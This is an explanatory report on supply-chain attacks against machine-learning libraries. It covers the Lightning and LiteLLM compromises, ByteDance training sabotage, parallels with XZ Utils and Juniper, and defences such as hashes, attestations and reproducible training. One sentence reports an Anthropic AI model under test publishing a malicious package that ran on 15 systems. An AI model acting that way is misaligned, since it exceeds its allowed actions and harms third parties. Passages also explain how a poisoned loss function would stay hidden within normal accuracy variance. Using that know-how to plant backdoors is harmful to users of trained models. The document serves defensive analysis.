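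Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, shows that these versions did not come from the project's build system. GitHub had no matching release. The packages came from a computer with a different version of Python, and only one of three related packages changed, although the real system publishes all three within seconds. The attacker must have had valid publishing access, but Costa could not tell whether it came from a leaked token, a hijacked account or a maintainer's own computer. According to Lightning AI's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), the cause was still under investigation on 12 May.

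Lightning AI does not say in its advisory how long the two versions were available. Costa says PyPI quarantined them "within hours". Hopper reported on the day of the attack that PyPI had already quarantined the project, and that the security company Socket had flagged both versions 18 minutes after upload.

The malicious code ran as soon as a program imported Lightning. It downloaded a program for running JavaScript and used it to search the computer. Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026) lists more than 80 places where the code looked for passwords, as well as accounts with Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. If the code found a token for npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, it spread by adding itself to every package that the token could publish. It also left files in the victim's repositories that would restart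 it when someone opened the project in the editor VS Code or in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

The attackers appear to have had access to more than PyPI. When a security researcher reported the problem on the project's GitHub page, an account connected with the project closed the report within about a minute and replied with a joke picture. Costa thinks someone had taken over the account or a maintainer's session.

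### Whether the Lightning attack changed any training code

A hidden change to training would have been easiest in the Lightning compromise, which also has the most detailed evidence. Costa compared version 2.6.3 with the last clean version, 2.6.1. The malicious part consisted of two new files, 19 lines that launched them and three lines that added them to the package. Another 28 files had changed, including internal code that works with PyTorch. Costa attributes those changes to three months of ordinary development, which the attacker had copied from the project's unreleased code.

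This is good evidence that the known malware did not touch the training code. It ran as a separate program, so to reach a model in training it would have needed something like the memory attack that Costales and colleagues built. The evidence is weaker for the 28 other files, because a small change to a loss calculation could be hidden among three months of genuine edits. Comparing each file with the project's public development branch would reveal such a change, provided the branch had not been tampered with.

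The origin of the malware also makes a hidden change unlikely. SafeDep's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised* reports that the JavaScript was byte-for-byte identical to code that attackers had put into packages for SAP business software a day earlier. They were using a general password-stealing tool and spread it through Lightning because it was another popular package.

### A malicious release from the project's own pipeline

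After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system to separate the steps from one another and add stronger checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM acknowledged that on 21 October 2026 the new system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The release went to PyPI and to the registries from which companies download ready-made server software. The company said the attacker had to defeat several independent controls. It withdrew the release the same day and later replaced its signing key.

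LiteLLM described the payload as compiled malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for running more code remotely. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) traces the theft to Python startup hooks, which is code that Python runs every time it starts. Such a hook can run even if the victim's program never imports the package.

In the Lightning attack, an investigator could see that the package had not come through the usual channel. The malicious LiteLLM release in October came through the project's usual channel with the project's own signature, so a user who checked its origin would have had less reason to suspect it. The tools for running further code also matter, because an attacker who can run any code can later change a stored model. Examining the original package would not show whether this had happened on a particular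 computer.

### Interference with training at ByteDance

The incident that most resembles the laboratory attacks on training concerned an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and did not involve a public package. The claims about it come from sources that differ greatly in reliability.

In October 2024 ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. The company said the interference had not affected its commercial products or large language models. It also said reports that the interference had disrupted thousands of graphics processors and cost millions of dollars were exaggerated.

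ByteDance then sued the former intern in a Beijing district court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Reuters reported the lawsuit in November 2024, citing Legal Weekly, a state-owned Chinese publication. The court agreed to hear the case, which does not mean it found the claim true.

The technical details come from the press and anonymous accounts online. Some press reports said that the intern had exploited the way a program loaded model files, the weakness that makes pickle dangerous. An anonymous open letter claimed that the intern had altered the PyTorch code on a shared computing cluster, including its random seeds, optimisers and data loading, and had changed colleagues' weights. ByteDance's public statement did not confirm this, and the intern reportedly denied responsibility.

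If the letter is accurate, someone has poisoned library code to change training results in a real attack. The alleged attacker targeted a private copy of the library and already had permission to use the computers. The letter describes sabotage rather than a backdoor, since colleagues saw their experiments fail and met to look for the cause. Even ByteDance's narrower account confirms that a person with access chose to interfere with training and had some motive other than selling passwords.

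### What the payloads have in common

The table compares the five package attacks. The figures for reach measure different things, because only two count downloads of the malicious versions.

| Package | Way in | Time exposed | Reach | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Same name on a public index | Up to about five days | Over 2,300 malicious downloads | Stole files and login keys |
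| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Build cache, then an old token | At least 21 hours in total | Almost 60 million downloads of all versions | Mined cryptocurrency |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Token stolen through a security scanner | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 malicious downloads | Stole credentials and files |
| Lightning, April 2026 | Valid publishing access of unknown origin | Hours | About 311,000 downloads on a normal day | Stole credentials and spread itself |
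| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The project's own release system | Less than a day | 15 to 20 million installations in a normal week (March figure) | Stole credentials and loaded further code |

Four of the five payloads stole information, and the fifth used the victims' processors. Other incidents fit the same pattern. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March also put password-stealing code into telnyx, a package for a telephone service. According to LiteLLM, a campaign in May 2026 published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and also compromised the Python package of Mistral, a French AI company. One unusual case involved no criminal. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that one of its own AI models, while being tested, had published a malicious Python package that ran on 15 systems.

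Credential theft suits this kind of attack because a stolen password is useful within minutes, and PyPI may remove the package in two or three hours. Attackers can also use stolen tokens to compromise other packages, as they did when they went from Trivy to LiteLLM. The same malware works in any package, as the SAP case shows.

A backdoor in a model is harder to profit from. Someone has to train a model with the malicious version during the hours it is available, then deploy the model where the attacker can present the trigger. The attacker also has to know what the model decides and gain something from a wrong answer. Few criminals who spread malware to thousands of strangers will know any of this. A spy agency or business rival targeting a particular victim might, but would have reason to avoid a popular package that security companies scan within minutes.

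### Why quiet changes could be missing from the record

Thefts leave signs that people notice. Ultralytics users saw their processors running at full speed, and LiteLLM users saw their computers crash. Socket's scan flagged Lightning, which suddenly contained a large disguised program that downloaded more software. Even so, the first malicious version of Ultralytics stayed available for 12 hours.

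A changed term in a loss function would cause none of these signs. The known incidents are therefore good evidence about attacks that people are likely to notice, but much weaker evidence about less noticeable ones.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose attackers have quietly altered ten packages, and each alteration has a 5% chance of coming to light. The probability that nobody has found any of them is

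0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

so an empty record is the most likely result. If each alteration had a 50% chance of discovery, the probability would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and an empty record would be strong evidence that there had not been ten. Nobody has measured the real chance of discovery for published packages. The laboratory results suggest that it is low for developers who check only accuracy, but higher for a project whose maintainers read every change.

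The investigations also focused on theft. In its advisory, Lightning AI told users to replace their passwords, rebuild affected computers and check their logs for suspicious activity. It did not ask them to check or retrain models they had made with the malicious versions. This advice was reasonable for the malware investigators had found, but it means few victims would have looked for an altered model. LiteLLM and an outside firm reviewed the package's last 20 releases and reported no "indicators of compromise", but these are traces such as suspicious files or the attackers' web addresses, and looking for them would not reveal a wrong formula.

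The Lightning malware collected keys to cloud accounts, where many companies keep their training data and finished models. A thief whose stolen key gave write access to such an account could replace a model file weeks later, and the victim might never connect the change with the package.

None of this is evidence that covert changes exist. The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 showed that patient, quiet attacks on open-source software do happen, though XZ Utils is a conventional library. In the public cases involving machine-learning packages, attackers got malicious code into widely used releases and used it for theft or cryptocurrency mining.

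## How the risk compares with that of conventional open-source software

The thefts through hijacked packages could have happened through any popular library. Three more unusual failures in conventional software help show what could go wrong in a machine-learning library: an accidental flaw in OpenSSL, a backdoor planted in XZ Utils, and an altered number in Juniper's network equipment.

### Heartbleed: a flaw nobody had time to find

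OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts connections between websites and their visitors. Version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, added a "heartbeat", a short message that one computer sends to check that another is still there. The sender states the message's length, and the other computer sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual length. If an attacker sent 3 bytes and claimed to have sent 500, the server returned the 3 bytes and another 497 from neighbouring memory, which could include passwords or the secret key that proves a website's identity. One request could extract about 64 kilobytes.

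*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that 24–55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable to the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL before the project disclosed it on 7 April 2014. By then the faulty code had been public for more than two years. The Register (2014) quotes the code's author, Robin Seggelmann, as saying that the OpenSSL developer who reviewed it also overlooked the missing check.

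Few people were paid to check OpenSSL's code before the Heartbleed bug was disclosed. According to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?*, 11 developers volunteered much of their time to OpenSSL, and its foundation had one full-time developer and had received $2,000 in donations the year before. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, told Communications of the ACM that visible code does not help if nobody has the time or inclination to look at it. Donations rose after the disclosure, and Krebs on Security (2015) reported that four people were working full time on OpenSSL a year later.

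The OpenCV palette flaw, which let an attacker take over a computer using an image file, was the same kind of mistake. In both cases, the program used a size value from an untrusted source without checking it.

### XZ Utils: a backdoor from a trusted maintainer

In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a small open-source library for compressing files. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the original maintainer to accept more help, and Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor.

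The attack on XZ Utils ultimately targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote computers. OpenSSH does not need XZ Utils, but several Linux distributions had modified it to load the library indirectly. The malicious code replaced one of OpenSSH's functions with its own, which let anyone with a particular private key run commands on the computer.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after noticing that logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using too much processor time. He reported it publicly on 29 March 2024. By then, the affected versions had reached the development editions of major Linux distributions but few production systems.

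Both main techniques of the XZ Utils backdoor have counterparts in machine-learning research. Using the backdoor required a private key, as with the signature backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, so reading the code did not let anyone else use it. The backdoor also replaced a function, much as one Python package overwrites another in the sketches by Gao and colleagues. XZ Utils did this in compiled code, so moving from Python to a compiled language would not rule it out.

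A slowdown is a less reliable clue in machine learning, because training time varies much more than the time a login takes.

### Juniper: an altered number that broke the encryption

Juniper Networks sells equipment that companies use to link their offices over encrypted connections. In 2008 its ScreenOS software began using Dual EC, a standardised random-number generator, to generate the secret keys for these connections. Two Microsoft cryptographers had shown the year before that Dual EC could contain a backdoor.

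Dual EC uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. A computer can multiply such points by whole numbers. From its secret state s, the generator outputs most of s × Q and uses s × P to make the next state. Anyone who knows the number d for which P = d × Q can work out the next state from an output, because

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

If the values were ordinary numbers, with Q as 5, d as 3 and P as 15, a generator in state 7 would output 7 × 5 = 35. The attacker would calculate 3 × 35 = 105, which equals 7 × P, and could then predict everything the generator will produce. Anyone could find d in this example by dividing 15 by 5. Nobody knows a practical way to do this division on the curve, but a person who chooses d first can easily calculate a matching Q. ScreenOS revealed 30 of the 32 bytes that the attacker needed, which left 65,536 possibilities to try.

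Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the incident from dozens of versions of ScreenOS. In 2012 an unknown person with access to Juniper's source code replaced Q. The software's self-test started the generator from a known state and compared the output with a stored answer, so the intruder changed that answer too. Juniper distributed the altered code until December 2015, when it found the change in its own code review.

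ScreenOS was supposed to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack. The second generator ran in a loop that continued while a counter was 31 or less, but another function set the counter to 32 first, so the loop never ran. Juniper's engineers apparently made this mistake themselves in 2008. The laboratory that certified the product missed it, and so did several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in that routine.

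Heartbleed and the XZ backdoor made a program do something it should never do, such as return memory that nobody had asked for. The altered ScreenOS still encrypted every connection and showed users no sign of a fault, and nobody without the secret value d could tell its random numbers from those of earlier versions. Juniper's case is therefore the nearest parallel to an altered model, even though the software was closed. A classifier with a backdoor in its weights also does its job and passes its accuracy tests, and the harmful weights look like any others. The changed self-test is also a warning, because someone who can edit a library's code can often edit its tests.

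Tampering is harder to spot in a newly trained model than it was in Juniper's code. Juniper's original Q was on record, so a reviewer could see that it had changed, but a new model has no correct weights to compare it with. The library itself is easier to check, because anyone can read a change to PyTorch's public code, while only Juniper could read the source of ScreenOS. Using a backdoor in a classifier can also leave evidence, since the attacker has to submit an input with the trigger and the victim may keep a copy, whereas eavesdropping on a Juniper connection left no trace on the device.

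### Dependencies and security discussion in 100 projects

Gao and colleagues also measured whether machine-learning projects are more exposed than others and whether their developers take more care. Hugging Face's transformers library had 305 direct and transitive dependencies. Requests, a popular package for fetching web pages, had 14. Suppose that each dependency has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one compromise is then

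1 − 0.999¹⁴ = 1.4% for requests, and 1 − 0.999³⁰⁵ = 26% for transformers

But these two packages are extremes, and the counts seem to include packages that only the libraries' developers need, so an ordinary user may install far fewer. In a fairer comparison, none of the Python packages from 50 popular Linux projects had more than 150 dependencies. However, that count leaves out the dependencies of the many Linux projects not written in Python.

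To measure how carefully projects guard against supply-chain attacks, the researchers collected 549,635 issues (reports or questions) and pull requests (proposed changes) from the 50 most popular projects under GitHub's deep-learning topic, and 302,033 from the 50 most popular Linux projects. They used GPT-3.5 to pick out items that might concern any of a list of safeguards against such attacks, then GPT-4 to identify which safeguards each item discussed. The table shows some of the results.

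| Project | Group | Issues and pull requests | Share about supply-chain safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-For-Beginners, a course | Machine learning | 279 | 13.98% |
| PyTorch Lightning | Machine learning | 17,225 | 4.31% |
| Transformers | Machine learning | 28,867 | 3.06% |
| TensorFlow | Machine learning | 60,711 | 1.83% |
| PyTorch | Machine learning | 119,366 | 1.40% |
| Keras | Machine learning | 18,293 | 0.87% |
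| linux-command, a reference guide | Linux | 594 | 12.79% |
| Podman | Linux | 22,554 | 4.82% |
| Node.js | Linux | 52,910 | 2.78% |
| Avalonia | Linux | 12,861 | 0.82% |

The spread was similar for machine-learning and conventional projects, in that most had low shares and a few had noticeably higher ones. Among the machine-learning projects, the basic frameworks tended to have lower shares than the projects built on them.

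The method's accuracy is uncertain. Two researchers checked 200 pull requests by hand and reported that the models found 97.8% of the relevant ones (recall) and that 78.9% of those flagged were relevant (precision). These percentages are possible only if at least 46 of the 200 (23%) were relevant, but in most projects the share was below 5%. The sample therefore probably did not come evenly from the whole collection. If it came from pull requests that GPT-3.5 had selected, the recall figure would not count the relevant ones GPT-3.5 had missed.

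The researchers also did not match the two groups. They chose projects by popularity and topic, so the Linux group contains a reference guide, a terminal program and Chatbox, a desktop program for talking to AI models. Libraries that do a comparable job, such as OpenSSL, would make a better control group. The comparison also gives every project the same weight, so PyTorch and TensorFlow count as only two projects out of 50, although they supplied a third of the machine-learning items.

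How much a project discusses security is a poor measure of how secure it is. Gao and colleagues found that most discussion of pinning a dependency to a specific version, the most widely discussed safeguard, was about making programs work reliably. A project that settled its security rules years ago might hardly discuss them now. PyTorch Lightning had one of the highest shares in the table, yet attackers published malicious versions of it in April 2026.

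No machine-learning project had even ten discussion items about preventive squatting, the practice of registering names that an attacker might use for a false package. The 2022 torchtriton attack depended on a name that PyTorch had not registered on PyPI.

The researchers also found that PyTorch had merged 737 of its 1,148 closed security-related pull requests, or 64%, compared with 80% for TensorFlow and 88% for PyTorch Lightning. They cite two rejected proposals to remove optional dependencies from PyTorch. A maintainer replied to one that the package was small and that removing it would add little value. The paper gives no such figures for the Linux projects, so it does not show that machine-learning maintainers are less receptive than others.

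### Where machine-learning libraries differ

People and money are spread unevenly across machine-learning projects, and this matters more to the comparison than size, since the Linux kernel is several times as large as TensorFlow. PyTorch has many contributors from large companies, but some of the code around it resembles OpenSSL in 2014, which had few maintainers and little funding. Examples include a model definition maintained by one student and YOLOv7, whose maintainers did not reply when auditors reported serious flaws. Such code can also put well-maintained software at risk, as when the XZ Utils attacker reached a carefully maintained program through a small library that the program happened to load.

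Review failed in all three conventional cases. OpenSSL's reviewer overlooked a mistake, Jia Tan had become one of the people who approve releases, and Juniper's certification laboratory did not notice that a safeguard never ran. Machine-learning projects face the same problems, and their reviewers must also judge whether a change to a formula is an improvement or an attack.

In both kinds of software, updates can fix vulnerabilities or introduce malicious code. Durumeric and colleagues found that 95 of the 100 most visited websites were safe within a day of Heartbleed's disclosure. But rapid updating also delivered the malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 to every system that installed the newest version. Machine-learning developers also have reason to delay updates because a new version of a framework can change a model's results.

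Native code (code compiled for the processor) is prone to the same memory errors in machine-learning libraries as in other software. Some of the native code that PyTorch calls, such as NVIDIA's cuDNN, is closed-source, so outsiders can examine it only by reverse-engineering the compiled program, as they did with ScreenOS.

Failures in conventional software can also go unnoticed for years, as Heartbleed and Juniper's altered Q did, but they are easier to check for than a model backdoor once people know about the problem. To find websites vulnerable to Heartbleed, Durumeric and colleagues sent each one a malformed heartbeat. A correct server would ignore it, so a reply meant that the server was vulnerable. No single test like this can show whether a model has a backdoor, unless the tester knows the trigger.

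### Repair after discovery

A software patch does not always undo the damage. The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL might have exposed a website's secret key, so the owner had to install the corrected version and also replace the key and its certificate. Most owners patched quickly, but Dumitraș (2014) reports that over 73% of the vulnerable certificates had still not been reissued three weeks after the disclosure.

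Sites that were slow to patch did worse. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% of those still vulnerable after 48 hours replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of that group kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. The share that completed the repair was therefore

0.10 × 0.86 = 8.6%

or about one site in 12.

Juniper's first repair was also incomplete. The company restored its original Q but kept the Dual EC generator, and did not commit to removing it until the press covered the research. Neither step could protect traffic that an eavesdropper had already recorded.

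Trained models have the same problem, and it is more expensive to fix. If a poisoned loss function has put a backdoor into the weights, installing a clean version of the library does not remove it. The repair depends on which code the attacker changed.

| Code the attacker changed | What remains after the library is fixed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function or data loading | Backdoored weights | Retrain the model with clean code |
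| Architecture | The backdoor in saved or exported copies of the architecture | Replace the architecture, and retrain if the change affected the weights |
| Deep-learning compiler | Backdoored compiled models | Compile the original model again |
| Prediction or resizing function | Wrong answers already given | Restart the program and review past decisions |
| Random noise that protects privacy | Published models that may reveal training data | Withdraw and retrain, though other people may keep copies |

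Retraining a large model can take weeks. It is a much bigger job than replacing a certificate, which most owners of slow-to-patch websites still did not do. Before retraining, the developer also has to know which models were trained with the bad version. That requires a record of every library version used in training, including transitive dependencies. Other people may have downloaded one of these models and fine-tuned it without ever installing the bad library. Their models could also contain the backdoor, since fine-tuning does not reliably remove it.

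Finding the malicious code can help developers work out which models to retrain. The code that trains a simple backdoor has to contain the trigger or a way of making it, so developers could add the trigger to some test pictures, see how their models respond, and retrain only the ones that fail. This would not work for a signature backdoor, because only the attacker can produce its trigger.

### Ordinary packages or a special case

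The best argument for treating machine-learning libraries as ordinary packages is that the recorded attacks aimed at theft and cryptocurrency mining, and the remedies are the same as for any other package. Juniper's case shows that changes with no visible effect occur in other software too. Maintainers also have limited time, and looking for a backdoor that no criminal is known to have used leaves less of it for protecting the tokens that criminals already steal.

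Gao and colleagues call this view a "false sense of security", because ordinary security tools could miss the changes they describe, and recognising those changes takes knowledge of machine learning. If they are right, the similar levels of security discussion in the two groups are worrying, because machine-learning projects face additional threats as well as the usual ones. The difficulty of repair supports their case, though they do not discuss it.

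Standard open-source security practices deserve priority, since every known attack on machine-learning libraries used a method common to attacks on other open-source software. But a project whose code trains models used for important decisions also needs reviewers who can judge changes to formulas, and its users need records of which code trained each model.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

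The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connect to a device or network. It does not distinguish machine-learning libraries from conventional software, and its requirements depend mainly on who supplies the product.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix for a flaw or within a month for an incident. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also design their products securely, deal with vulnerabilities and supply security updates.

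Open-source projects can come under the EU Cyber Resilience Act's lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* defines these as organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use and play a main part in keeping it viable. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, it must also report exploited flaws and severe incidents to the extent that it takes part in developing the product. Mondaq and Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) both give 11 December 2027 as the starting date for stewards, though ENISA's factsheet gives no separate date for them.

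The PyTorch Foundation, the non-profit that hosts PyTorch, appears to fit the definition of a steward. A student who publishes an architecture file is not a steward, because the term covers only organisations. A company that supplies open-source software as part of its business may count as a manufacturer, with all of a manufacturer's duties. Some cases are hard to classify, and the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 has a section on open-source software, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

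The reporting rules suit theft better than hidden changes to a model. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if reliable evidence shows that someone has used it without the system owner's permission. If a researcher found a poisoned loss function in a library before anyone knew of an attack that used it, the manufacturer might have nothing to report, unless the change itself counted as a severe incident. The duty to supply security updates, which applies from December 2027, could matter more. If a backdoor is in a product's weights, an effective update would have to include a retrained model.

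## How well tests, code review and signed releases catch a change

A supplier can report or repair a harmful change only after someone has found it. Accidental programming errors that produce wrong numbers without an error message give some idea of how likely a deliberate change is to be found, because both go through the same tests and code review.

### Mistakes that gave no error message

In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) searched 1,168 closed bug reports for silent bugs in the version of Keras supplied with TensorFlow. They found 77 that someone had reproduced, that had not stopped the program from running, and that the developers had fixed. They then asked 103 TensorFlow users which kinds they had encountered.

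| Effect of the bug | Share of the 77 bugs | Users who had met one |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 29.9% | 45% |
| Wrong setting of a parameter | 20.8% | 48% |
| Wrong message on the screen | 19.5% | 34% |
| Model changes when saved or reloaded | 13.0% | 47% |
| Output has the wrong shape | 7.8% | 51% |
| Slower running or more memory | 5.2% | 55% |
| Wrong structure of the model | 3.9% | 28% |

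Some of these bugs closely resemble changes an attacker might make. In one, a user set the learning rate to 0, which should have stopped training, but the optimiser ignored the new setting and the value being trained fell from 0.90 to 0.005 over the next ten steps. In another, a small model's accuracy dropped from 100% to 50% when the user saved it and immediately reloaded it, because Keras had altered the weights. Tambon and colleagues gave 13 of the 23 wrong calculations their highest severity rating, which is for bugs that change a model's results.

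A milder bug made Keras report the wrong average loss when batches differed in size, because it gave each batch equal weight. For example, if a batch of two examples had a mean loss of 10 and a batch of one had a loss of 9, Keras reported (10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5 instead of (2 × 10 + 9) / 3 ≈ 9.67. Training used the correct values, so only the reported average was wrong.

All 77 bugs reached users of a framework that had professional developers and a large set of tests. One survey respondent wrote of a wrongly set parameter, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway". Tambon and colleagues also cite other researchers' experiments with planted faults. Frameworks' unit tests were worse at catching faults that changed a parameter's value, and some faults did not alter a model's accuracy.

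The study cannot show what share of silent bugs people find, because it counted only bugs that someone had noticed and fixed. Deliberate changes should be harder to find than these bugs, because an attacker can write code that acts only on a trigger, whereas the learning-rate bug affected everyone who used that feature.

### A loss of accuracy within the normal variation

A drop in accuracy is the sign developers are most likely to notice, but accuracy also varies between runs of the same training code because the starting weights and the order of the training data differ. Graphics processors may also add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a standard test of training speed, reports considerable variation between runs of a program that learns to play Go, even with a fixed random seed.

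How much accuracy varies depends on the task. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports that 80 training runs of a ResNet-50 classifier on the same small set of pictures had an average accuracy of 58%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) ran three experiments five times on every combination of 13 hardware and four software set-ups, producing 780 results. Even in deterministic examples, accuracy varied over a range of more than 6% when only the hardware or software differed. A developer who sees accuracy change after a framework update could therefore attribute it to ordinary variation rather than tampering.

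Suppose a classifier averages 90.0% when trained with a clean library and 89.7% with an altered one. Individual runs have a standard deviation of one point in both cases. If the developer trains once with each library, the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of

√(1² + 1²) = 1.41 points

The true gap of 0.3 points is about a fifth of that, and the altered library will give the better result 42% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer would need about

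2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.3² = 174

runs with each library. Few people could afford this, and most have no clean library set aside for comparison. The poisoned loss function that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested cost at most 0.4 points in their main image experiments.

Researchers normally use a less strict standard. According to *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025), they often call a result reproducible if several runs give overlapping results with no statistical difference. With five runs per library, the difference between the two averages would still have a standard deviation of 0.63 points, so the altered library would usually pass this test.

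Comparing individual answers is little better than comparing accuracy. Suppose two clean runs each make 500 mistakes on 10,000 pictures, and 300 of those mistakes are on the same pictures. The runs have identical accuracy, but on 400 pictures one is right and the other wrong. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) points out that accuracy does not measure this disagreement, known as churn. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) finds that the errors of repeated runs behave roughly as if they were independent. A few hundred changed answers are therefore not evidence of tampering.

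### Fixed versions and file hashes

The simplest check on the library itself is pinning, where the developer names the exact version of every package to install, including transitive dependencies, instead of accepting the newest. LiteLLM reported that the March 2026 attack did not affect users of its official server image, which pins its dependencies.

In October the official LiteLLM images were infected. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), PyPI offered the malicious version for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the image tagged "latest" contained it for 2 hours and 34 minutes. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version was safe.

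A version number is only a label, so an attacker may be able to move it to another file, as happened with the Trivy scanner. A hash can reveal such a switch because it is calculated from the file's contents. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single character gives a completely different number. Python's installer can compare each package with a list of hashes and refuse any that do not match.

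Lohn complained in 2021 that most machine-learning libraries did not check the hashes of downloads, and that those that did often used an older method, MD5. Attackers had been able to defeat MD5 for 15 years by making a harmless file and a malicious file with the same hash. This weakness mainly helps someone who prepares both files, such as a dishonest publisher. Matching the hash of a file that someone else has already published is far harder, even with MD5, so an outsider who intercepts a download gains less than Lohn suggests. Moving to SHA-256 removes the problem. After the March attack, LiteLLM published SHA-256 hashes for all the releases it had audited.

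Neither pinning nor hashing shows whether the chosen version was good. If a developer pinned a library after someone had poisoned its loss function, they would keep the poisoned version, and its hash would still match. Pinning also delays security fixes.

Some of the benefit comes from waiting to install a new release. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies detected the October release within six minutes of publication. A rule against installing any version less than a day old would have avoided four of the five recorded package attacks, all except torchtriton, which was available for up to five days. But the rule works only if other people find the problem during the wait. Their scanners look for stolen passwords and suspicious downloads, so a wrong term in a formula could go unnoticed for much longer than a day.

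### Signatures and build records

A digital signature on a package shows that someone with the project's signing key approved that exact file. It protects users from a copy that a third party altered in transit. It did not protect users of LiteLLM in October 2026, because the project's own pipeline had signed the malicious release.

The project had tightened its release pipeline after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases went through a private repository and PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which accepts uploads from a registered build process without a stored password. The project signed its server images, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. Earlier that week, though, the team had temporarily extended publishing rights so that two engineers could send customers daily fixes.

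The attacker had access tokens for three engineers' GitHub accounts. One engineer was an owner of the project's GitHub organisation, and the attacker used that token to switch off a branch's protection and change the build instructions. The attacker then used the second engineer's account to approve the release and the third's to delete the logs. Requiring two people to approve a release does not protect against an intruder who controls both of their accounts.

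An attestation is a signed record of where, how and from which source a package was built, so a user can compare each entry with what it should be. The altered instructions had taken the source from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. Help Net Security reports that the build records for the server image listed the false repository. A program that compared the recorded source with the expected name, character by character, would have rejected the image even though its signature was valid.

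After the March attack, LiteLLM (2026) had said it was adding build records under SLSA, a standard for attestations, so that users could verify that a release came from the project. The October release did come from the project's pipeline, so that check alone was too weak. Users also need a rule that specifies the permitted source and, preferably, build instructions.

An attacker who expected such a rule could put the harmful code into the genuine repository. The attestation would then be accurate and pass every check. This would still be an improvement, because the code would be public and a reviewer could find it.

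In November LiteLLM began signing releases without a stored key. A signing service gives each build a short-lived certificate, so there is no long-lived key to steal. This signing method would probably not have prevented the October release, because the attacker controlled the build that would have received the certificate.

### Rebuilding packages and repeating training

The official source code of LiteLLM 1.107.0 on GitHub did not contain the malware, according to IT-Administrator. TecnoAndroid reports that the attacker did not change the application's code but added three files to the package. Someone who built the package from the official source and compared it with the one on PyPI would have found the extra files. A user of Ultralytics noticed the 2024 attack through a similar comparison.

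A reproducible build gives anyone who starts from the same source a bit-for-bit identical package, so several people can independently check a release by comparing hashes. LiteLLM's package consists mostly of readable Python source files, so even an inexact comparison is useful.

PyTorch and TensorFlow are harder to check by rebuilding, because so much of each package is compiled C++. To get an identical binary, a tester has to use the same compiler, settings, dependency versions and list of target processors, and remove date stamps and file paths. If the hashes differ, the tester must find out whether the cause is an attack or a forgotten setting, which can mean examining machine code. A rebuild also cannot check closed components such as NVIDIA's cuDNN, which the tester has to take as supplied.

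Rebuilding also depends on a trustworthy compiler, a problem Wheeler's test addresses by using a second compiler. Neither rebuilding nor his test can reveal harmful code in the public source.

Training can be made reproducible in the same sense, at least for some models. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) replaces the random starting weights with fixed ones, presents the batches in a fixed order, and avoids operations whose rounding changes from run to run. Avoiding those operations lengthened training by 1% for one network. With all three changes, independent runs of a different network produced identical weights, which the researchers confirmed by hash.

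This would make possible a version of Wheeler's comparison that ordinary training rules out:

1. Train the model with the installed copy of the framework.
2. Train it again, on the same hardware, with a copy of the same version rebuilt from its source.
3. Compare the hashes of the two weight files.

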